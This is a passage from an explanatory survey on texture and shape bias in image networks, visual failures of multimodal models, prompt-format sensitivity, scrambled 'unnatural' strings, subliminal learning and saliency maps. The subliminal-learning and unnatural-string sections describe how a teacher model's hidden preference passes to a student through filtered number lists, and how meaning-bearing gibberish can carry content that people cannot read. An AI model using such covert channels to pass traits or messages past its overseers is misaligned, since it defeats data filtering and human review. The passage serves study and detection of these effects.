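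Kayyam's evidence comes from small networks trained on images 28 pixels wide. Every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so either shape or texture was enough to classify them. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks classified by texture. One of the networks, a multilayer perceptron, has no convolution but also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution can't be the whole explanation for the preference. Stripes and dots may be easier to detect than the difference between a small square and a small circle.

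A version of the convolutional network that kept fewer neurons active relied more on shape, even though its training was the same. This supports Kayyam's claim that design matters, but the improvement did not carry over to textured images of digits and clothes. Cutler and colleagues' experiment also counts against a general texture bias. They too put the texture only on the object, yet four of their five networks, including three convolutional ones, gave more shape answers than texture answers.

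The evidence that training affects which cues a network uses comes mainly from ResNet50. Burgert and colleagues compared two networks of this design and found that the one with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy after local shuffling, while the other kept 28%. When they trained the same design on medical images, it depended more on colour. When they trained it on aerial and satellite images, it depended more on texture, as one might expect when fields and housing estates differ mostly in surface pattern. A preference built into the design would not have shifted so much with the data.

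Training does not explain everything. EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy after local shuffling despite modern training, and MobileNetV3 kept 22%. Some modern training methods also remove blocks from the training images, which is somewhat like shuffling, so part of ResNet50's gain may come from training on damaged images. Burgert and colleagues leave open how much design and training each matter.

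Training meant to reduce texture bias had surprisingly little effect in the tests by Cutler and colleagues. On flat images, an ordinary ResNet50 had a texture bias of 44%, compared with 42% for one trained partly on pictures repainted in artistic styles and 41% for one trained partly on blurred pictures. Training directly on the task worked much better. The researchers retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer, using images in which texture was useless. Before retraining, the model recognised 62% of the shaded objects by shape. Afterwards, it recognised 97.7% of the shaded objects and 83.4% of the flat ones. Much of the shape information was evidently already decodable from the earlier layers, but the classifier had underused it.

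The same 100 digital objects appeared in training and testing, so the retrained network may have partly memorised their outlines. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that networks ignore shape because they can't detect it. A network's design could still limit the kinds of shape it can recognise. Broken outlines test this better than cue conflicts because they contain no competing texture, and more than a thousand networks did badly on them.

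### What current models get wrong

Most of the networks in these studies only classify images, but the leading AI models now accept both pictures and text, and answer most simple questions about pictures correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of these models in November 2026 on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of which included an image. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people scored 90.8% on the 136 original questions, from which the researchers made the rest, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four people solved.

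The questions come in groups of four close variants, and under a stricter score, a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this score, and the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Astra's accuracy on single tries was 97.8%. If each answer independently had that chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. Its actual score is higher because it repeatedly makes mistakes on the same few questions.

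Most of the remaining mistakes are visual. Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% to visual perception. A second model attributed 72%. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped little with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon worked at high effort instead of low, its strict score rose from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision, compared with 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following.

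People and models also found different questions hard. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between their accuracies was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the hardest tasks for models. This may be partly because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it. In subjects where models are strong, they may have needed trickier questions, which more people would also get wrong. But the mismatch also appears within the final set, where the models scored 89% on questions that all four people solved and 93% on those that one person missed.

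Different models often fail the same questions. In one group of four variants of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers.

The gap is much wider on tasks that require a careful search of the whole picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 such problems, including counting connected regions and following paths. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Newer models have since appeared, so the best score may now be higher. In November, *HumanSightBench* (2026) still found consistent weaknesses in models across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy and that were designed so that general knowledge alone would not give the answer.

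None of these three tests changes shape and texture separately, so they can't show which cue caused a model's error. Kelly and colleagues found that partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, played a role in 16% of the failures. A person separates the keys by following each outline past the point where another key covers it. The models may be bad at this for the same reason that image networks fail on broken outlines, but confirming that would take an experiment that varies only the outlines.

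## Do language models respond to features of text that readers ignore?

A language model receives something quite different from what a reader sees, although text might appear less open to mismatches than photographs because people and models seem to receive the same words. Experiments with layout, scrambled text and lists of numbers have found that models respond to properties of text that readers ignore or cannot detect.

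### What a language model receives

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are usually words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. The model looks up a starting set of activations for each number, so it never receives the letters. To predict the next token, it gives every token in the list a logit, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities.

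Readers see "bear", "Bear" and "bears" as forms of one word, but they can be unrelated tokens in a language model's vocabulary, as can "bear" with and without a space before it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had to remove 43 tokens to exclude ten animals' names from an experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Capitals, spaces and line breaks therefore change the model's input, and the model has to learn from its training text which of these changes matter.

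A model that reads text as tokens also doesn't directly see how words are spelled. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could count a given letter in a list of 11 to 13 words. It was right 27.3% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. After training on 39,600 examples with answers, it was right 97.6% of the time, so a model can learn how its tokens are spelled. The task also requires counting, so tokens may not explain all the mistakes it made before training.

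### The same question in a different layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prompt's format affects accuracy. They wrote a grammar of formats that an ordinary user might choose, which differ in details such as separators, spacing and capitals. One prompt might use "Question:" and another "QUESTION -". They then searched the grammar for the formats with the highest and lowest accuracy on each task. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the gap between the two reached 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. For GPT-3.5 the largest gap was 56 points, but the median was 6.4. Testing more formats can widen these gaps but not narrow them, because they compare the best format found with the worst.

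Newer studies report smaller effects. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still somewhat sensitive. *dQwen3.5* (2026) tested small diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens over several rounds instead of writing them in order. Replacing the default markers around program code with plainer ones raised accuracy on programming problems by 0.2 to 6.2 points in models with up to 1.4 billion core weights. The gain shrank as model size increased, and the plainer markers lowered accuracy in the largest models.

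Even small effects can change which model looks better. In the same tests, two models of similar size, each trained on 50 billion tokens, scored 34.2% and 30.4% with the default markers, but 34.4% and 35.4% with the plain ones. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions also changed the models' ranking.

Some of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks, using five sets of formatting instructions. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the scoring program could read the answer. A program designed to read "B" may mark "I would choose B" as wrong, even when B is correct. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026)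 cites a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, which also found that rigid scoring can inflate apparent sensitivity.

A change of format resembles an adversarial change to an image, because a person would give the same answer before and after it. However, people can see a change of format and consider it irrelevant, so a photograph with altered contrast is a closer comparison. Format also affects the model's answers even though nothing in these experiments suggests that a colon or a capital letter carries information about the right answer, whereas the hidden patterns in images do predict the label.

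### Scrambled text that models can still use

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for strings that seem like gibberish but keep their meaning for a model. For a sentence S, they searched for the string x that maximises

sum over models M and tasks t of log P_M(S | x, t)

Here P_M(S | x, t) is the probability that model M reproduces S when given x and an instruction t, such as a request to translate x into ordinary language. The search began with the sentence's words in random order, with exclamation marks inserted. At each step, it used gradients to find candidate replacements for single tokens and kept the candidate that made S most probable. The search used two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

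The researchers then gave the strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about them in plain English. One set of strings described things that do not exist, so that the models could not answer from memory. Another set contained 100 easy arithmetic problems. The table gives the five models' average accuracy.

| | Original text | Shuffled words with exclamation marks | Optimised strings |
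|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Easy arithmetic | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search therefore added something that models not used in it could use. But shuffled words alone were enough to answer about half the questions on invented facts, and the optimised strings still contained many of the original words. The string for a problem about starfish kept the numbers 7, 5 and 14 and the words "starfish", "collected" and "arms", from which a patient reader could also recover some of the problem. When Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time, the tokens from the original sentence generally had the largest effect on the model's activations. Searches that excluded the original tokens worked much worse.

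Another test used the strings as training data. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, shortened the instructions, and replaced them with optimised strings. After training on these pairs, Llama-3-70B scored 74.8% on a set of standard tests, compared with 76.0% for the readable instructions and 62.7% for random tokens. The smaller Llama-3-8B scored 54.7% with the optimised strings, 55.7% with the readable instructions and 49.9% with random tokens. Because the smaller model did nearly as well with random tokens, the larger one provides better evidence that the strings carried usable meaning.

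*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tests both people and models on text that a model has rewritten for other models without trying to keep it readable. The rewritten text no longer worked as ordinary language for people.

These strings resemble the image fragments that Carter and colleagues studied, because in both cases a model gets the right answer from remnants that look meaningless to people. They are less like non-robust features, which occur in ordinary photographs, because the strings are artificial and their effect depends largely on ordinary words that survived the scrambling.

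### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can take on another model's preferences by training on lists of numbers the other model wrote, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They gave one model, the teacher, an instruction saying that it loved, for example, pandas, and asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. A filter discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the teacher's answers, without the instruction, and asked it to name its favourite animal.

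As a control, a second student trained in the same way on numbers from a model that had no such instruction. With Qwen2.5-7B, the student trained on a teacher's numbers generally named the teacher's animal more often than the control student did. In a version with politicians, the student of a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

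The effect was also uneven. Student models whose teachers had a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Preferences transferred more weakly through chess moves than through numbers, and a third model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's. Given one list of each kind, it would pick out the teacher's only 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A single list may contain very little evidence of which model wrote it, even if the whole dataset contains a lot. Suppose one number makes up 1% of the control's output and 1.2% of the teacher's. If each list has ten numbers, that number would appear in roughly a tenth of the lists from either model. But among 100,000 numbers from each model, it would appear about 1,000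 times in the control's dataset and 1,200 times in the teacher's, a difference far larger than the chance variation of about 30.

Tang and colleagues tested whether such frequencies are enough. They counted how often a teacher's lists began with each number, then drew new numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in three small Pythia models, but 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. The signal's form therefore seems to vary between models. In some of them, a filter might detect it by comparing number frequencies with those in a clean dataset.

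### The theorem about a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by Δ. The student takes one small step of gradient descent to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some set of inputs. Let J be the table of rates at which those outputs change with each weight. The two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, so with squared error the student's weights change by

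δ = η·Jᵀ·J·Δ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δᵀδ = η·|JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step that lowered some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, ignoring higher-order terms.

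A model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's preference from an unrelated task. The model's output on that task is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Both weights start at 0. The teacher's training raises a to 0.2, so its output on the unrelated task also becomes 0.2. A student with the same starting weights and a learning rate of η = 0.5 raises both weights by 0.1 to match that output. Its preference for owls therefore rises to 0.1, although it never trained on data about owls.

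If the student instead starts with a = 0 and b = 1, its unrelated output is 1, which is too high, so the same rule lowers both weights by 0.4. The student's output now matches the teacher's exactly, but its preference for owls has fallen to −0.4. Even when the student and teacher start with the same weights, the preference passes to the student only if the unrelated output reflects the teacher's change. In this example, it wouldn't if that output were b alone.

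Zhang and Chen tested the theorem's setting with small image networks. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had six extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student began with the same random weights and learned only to match the extra outputs on random noise, yet it recognised digits nearly as well as the teacher. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that with fewer extra outputs, fewer directions of change in the network's features can reach the student.

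In another test, the teacher learned to classify both digits and clothing, then learned to confuse trousers with sandals. The student learned to match only the teacher's digit logits on pictures of digits. About 41% of the confusion transferred to the student in a narrow fully connected network, but almost none did in convolutional networks. As the theorem implies, the confusion could transfer only if the teacher's change affected the outputs that the student copied.

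The theorem covers only one small training step, while language models take many. They also usually learn from the numbers the teacher happened to generate rather than from its full list of probabilities. Zhang and Chen found that transfer through the extra outputs rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point. The theorem helps explain subliminal learning, but it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

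### How a preference changes the numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average shift in the teacher's activations when it was told to love an animal. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and training on clean numbers hardly did. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Resetting the student's own shift to its original value removed more than half of its new preference.

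In their account, this direction affects both what the model writes about animals and which numbers it chooses, though its effect on the numbers is peculiar to that model. Overlap between the features would make this easier to understand. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025), a blog post, reports that suppressing superposition in toy models also suppressed subliminal learning. If the same holds in large models, interference between features could contribute to both subliminal learning and adversarial examples.

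### Which limits have held up?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect was strongest for additions of medium size and vanished when they trained all the weights. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Feng (2026) found that both results came from the training settings. With a suitable learning rate and up to a million examples, the effect appeared for additions of every size and when training changed all the weights.

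Nief and colleagues found another limit that is harder to dismiss. A preference learned this way may appear only in contexts similar to those in training. In one case, a student model trained with Qwen's default opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same instruction, but in 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%.

Transfer was much more common when the teacher and student started from the same weights, but it did not require this. When both were copies of the same Pythia model, Tang and colleagues found that 97% of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Chance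 alone would rarely have produced more than about 2%. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition under which transfer should occur but does not rule it out elsewhere.

Skills can also pass from one model to another. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student model on their letter-counting teacher model's answers to unrelated questions, after removing anything about letters or spelling. In the best version, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

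Some student models apparently learn the topic of a teacher's preference more than the attitude. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that expressed either love or hatred of cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher expressed love for it and 3% when the teacher expressed hatred. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related trait sometimes transfers more strongly than the teacher's own.

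Amjith and colleagues used a model that processes both text and images, so they could also check whether the numbers had changed how it represented images. In 53 of 56 students, the activations for unrelated images moved towards those for images of the teacher's topic. When a student replaced the text-reading part of an image generator, requests for a favourite cute creature produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often.

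Subliminal learning is closer to Wallace's experiment, in which a network learned to recognise digits from another network's labels for pictures of clothing, than to the experiment with relabelled images. It does resemble the relabelled-image experiment in that a network learns something no person could learn from the visible content. But the hidden patterns in those images predicted the right class for ordinary photographs, and several types of network could learn them. The lists of numbers used in subliminal learning contain evidence about the model that generated them, not about owls or cats, and a close copy of that model can use this evidence best.

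## What does a saliency map compute, and why can it mislead?

Someone who suspects that a network recognises cows by the grass can use a saliency map to check one photograph. An attribution method calculates the map's scores with an exact formula, but even a correctly calculated map will mislead people who misunderstand what the scores measure.

### From gradients to Shapley values

Let f(x) be the output that someone wants to explain, usually the logit or probability of one class, and let xᵢ be one input value. The simplest method, which Simonyan and colleagues used, is the plain gradient. It scores each input by its entry in the input gradient,

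∂f/∂xᵢ

or by the size of that number without its sign. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the input's value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, this variant's scores and the constant term add up exactly to the output. For 3x₁ − x₂ + 2 at the point (2, 1), the scores are 6 and −1, and adding the constant 2 gives the output, 7.

Both methods fail where the output levels off, a problem known as saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function

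f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Here f equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and both methods give x a score of 0. Yet x is the only input, and changing it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes the same problem in a large image network that correctly labeled a photograph of a fireboat with probability 0.999961. Gradient times input, summed over all pixels, came to only 0.000046, and the map highlighted irrelevant pixels below a bridge. The softmax probably caused much of this. When a probability is close to 1, its gradient contains a factor of about 1 minus that probability, here 0.000039, so the probability hardly changes even if the logit is still rising steeply.

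Sundararajan and colleagues' solution was integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

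The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over all inputs, of each input's gradient times the distance that input moves. Adding up these changes therefore gives the whole change in the output.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. The score of input j is

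φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are available. The formula gives the change in output from adding input j, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), with missing inputs set to 0, the first input added changes the output by 0 and the second changes it by 1, so each input scores ½ on average.

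An ordinary network can't run with inputs missing, so computing v(S) requires substitutes for the inputs outside S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three options: fixed baseline values, values drawn from other examples, or values drawn only from examples that match the inputs in S. The last two give different scores when inputs are correlated. A photograph has too many sets of pixels to test them all, so programs such as SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, test a sample of sets or blank out pixels in groups.

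Two other methods use a network's intermediate layers. Grad-CAM weights each activation map in a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps, and enlarges the positive part of the sum to the size of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it in proportion to what they added to its total.

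### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients explain an input relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline can change every score. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 for every black pixel, so these pixels score 0 even if the network uses them to recognise a black cat.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify the same handwritten digits and always make the same predictions. One receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are identical, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both produce different maps for the two networks. A pixel value of zero is black for the first network and white for the second. The integrated gradients match again when both networks use a black image as the baseline.

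The scores also depend on the path from the baseline. For f = x₁x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input a score of ½. A path that raises x₁ first gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. Both sets of scores are complete. The inventors of integrated gradients argued that only their method meets a few reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples, and proves that the method is unique under other sets of requirements. Such proofs can justify the straight line only to someone who needs the properties they require.

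### Inputs that only cancel noise

Suppose one sensor records a signal z, which is +1 or −1, plus a disturbance d. A second sensor records only the disturbance:

x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d

The best predictor of z is x₁ − x₂, which recovers z exactly. By itself, x₂ carries no information about z, but it helps the model cancel the noise in x₁. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. If z = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3. The gradient is (1, −1), while gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero both give 4 and −3. A map of these scores would mark the second sensor almost as strongly as the first.

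In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how popular methods behave on a more general version of this 2014 example. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and the usual forms of SHAP all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. So did LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input. The suppressor's weight could be more than twice that of the informative input.

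Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an everyday example, in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Here "diabetes" is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the rest. A reading of 125 is typical of both a healthy patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrates and a diabetic patient who ate none. A good model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes when the breakfast was large, so large breakfasts get negative Shapley values. Someone who took these values as medical evidence would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes, although the two are unrelated in this example.

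Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that an input should get a score only if it is statistically associated with what the model predicts, so they consider it a fault to score suppressors. Their reason is that people use the scores to check models against expert knowledge and to look for causes. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may then wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease, or that the model is faulty.

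The main counterargument is that the model depends on the suppressor. If someone unplugged the second sensor, so that x₂ was always 0, the output would be z + d, which would often be wrong. Changing x₂ while x₁ stays the same also changes the output, which is the usual test of whether a model uses an input. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim only to find the inputs a model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. Someone refused a loan may want to know how the model treated their data, whereas a biologist may want to know what the data reveal about a disease.

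Requiring an association can also hide inputs that matter. In the earlier example where the label is the product of two random inputs, neither input predicts the label alone. The Pattern method scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, so it would give both inputs a score of 0, as it correctly does for the second sensor. Martin and Haufe accept that judging inputs one at a time misses such combinations. Their own method avoids this by using a causal diagram, which people often don't have. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended Pattern to non-linear models and reduced the scores of irrelevant inputs in tests with known answers.

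The suppressor's score therefore describes the model accurately and misleads only when someone reads it as a fact about z. The map can't show whether that reading is safe, because a model with the same weights would produce the same scores if x₁ and x₂ were independent cues, and each score would then reflect real evidence. In a photograph, a translucent watermark over an animal could be a suppressor, although Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that maps highlight watermarks largely regardless of their role.

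### Different maps for identical predictions

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If someone adds the same function g(x) to every logit, each exponential is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels:

e^(fᵢ + g) / sum of e^(fⱼ + g) = e^fᵢ / sum of e^fⱼ

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, but it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single logit may contain no information about how a network tells classes apart.

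Suppose a photograph has a cow logit of 2.0 and a camel logit of 0.5, and g is 50 times the brightness of one corner pixel. If its brightness is 0.2, the logits rise to 12.0 and 10.5, but the probability of "cow" stays at 82%. The gradient maps for both classes, however, now have a bright spot in the corner. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this effect on VGG19, a standard image network. After a similar alteration, maps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while maps based on probabilities did not change.

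Integrated gradients of a logit change too, because they must add up to the difference in that logit between the baseline and the input, which g alters. Explaining the probability avoids this problem but brings back saturation when the network is very confident. The difference between two logits, such as cow minus camel, is often a better choice, because g cancels and the softmax has not flattened the result. The map then has a clearer purpose, which is to explain why the network chose "cow" over "camel".

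People don't normally add such a function on purpose, and the gradients of ordinary networks often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a logit may partly measure how typical an image is of its class, since e^fᵢ(x), suitably scaled, can serve as a probability density over images of class i. The gradient of the cow logit would then show which changes make the picture more typical of a cow. These could include giving the animal four clear legs, which would also make the picture more typical of a camel.

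To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on small photographs in 100 classes, with an added penalty that made the implied density match real images better or worse. They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with an average value. Accuracy held up best in the network with the better match and worst in the one with the poorer match. The better-matched network's gradients were also better than the original network's own gradients at identifying pixels the original network could do without. This suggests the maps reflect what is in the images at least as much as how a particular network classifies them. However, a simple penalty on the size of the gradient worked about as well, so the benefit may come from smoother functions rather than from a better density.

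### Cues that belong to other images

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made images out of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The digit was equally likely to be in either block. Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

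When the digit was always in the top block, the maps of newly trained networks highlighted only the digit. The images still contained the pattern, so its lines alone can't explain why the earlier maps highlighted it. Shah and colleagues call the effect feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where cues appear in other images.

An input of two numbers can show the same effect. One number is the cue, which is +1 or −1, and the other is 0. The cue can be in either position, so the sum x₁ + x₂ always gives the right label. For the input (1, 0), the gradient of the sum is (1, 1), so the empty position scores as high as the one with the cue. The gradient correctly reflects that a cue in the second position would change the output, but this input has no cue there. The AGOP marks such positions too, but it is an average over a dataset, while people expect a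 saliency map to explain one image.

A linear model has the same gradient for every example, so it can't avoid leakage. More flexible networks could avoid it, but Shah and colleagues show that they may not. Their theorem covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and inputs made of d blocks, where the cue is always in one of the first d/2. In this setting, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large in each of those d/2 blocks and zero in the rest. The theorem doesn't show that training always finds this classifier, but in an experiment with ten inputs, five of which could contain the cue, an ordinary network had equal gradients for all five.

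When a network of the same design was trained adversarially, its saliency map marked only the input with the cue. The adversary could change each input by up to 0.35. A network can resist such changes by ignoring any value between −0.35 and 0.35, which would also make its gradient zero at the empty positions.

Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on ordinary images. They trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the new networks did better with the smallest-gradient pixels when less than 40% of the pixels were kept. On photographs of house numbers, they did better with the largest-gradient pixels. Leakage may explain part of the poor result on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the test measures which pixels are informative to a new network, and the original network may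 have used others.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

In the saturation example, integrated gradients give x a score of 1 at a point where small changes to x have no effect. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that such scores generally can't show how an output responds when an input changes. Their theorem applies to any method with two properties. The first is completeness, in a form that allows the baseline to be a whole set of inputs:

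φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The second property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then input j must get the score the method would give it for fⱼ alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Imagine a user who looks at one input's score and has to decide whether the output rises or falls when that input increases slightly. Let p be the user's worst success rate over all the models in which it rises, and let q be the worst success rate over all those in which it falls. The theorem states that

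p + q ≤ 1

A user who flips a coin and ignores the score achieves p = q = 0.5. A user who is right at least 80% of the time about every rising model will be right at most 20% of the time about at least one falling model. The same limit applies to other pairs of behaviours, such as whether the output responds to an input. The theorem requires only that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ReLU networks can compute.

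A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the point is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. By completeness, the score is f(1) − f(0). Between 0.8 and 1.2, model A equals x − 1, which rises, and model B equals 1 − x, which falls. Both equal 0 at x = 1. Below 0.8, each model can continue in a straight line to any value at x = 0. If both equal −5 there, both scores are 5, and if both equal 0, both scores are 0. The score therefore contains no information about whether the output rises or falls near x = 1. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because a model can depend on just one of them.

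The plain gradient distinguishes the two models, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always show whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. It can fail for larger changes, as it does under saturation.

The theorem concerns the worst cases in a very large family of models, so it doesn't establish how well the scores work for networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but not on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, whereas people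 usually look at whole regions of a saliency map, so we can learn little from these tests about whether a map can locate an object such as a cow.

The theorem also does not apply to linear models, where the scores do describe the model's behaviour, or to methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient. Integrated gradients remain a valid way to divide the difference between the outputs for an input and a baseline among the input features.

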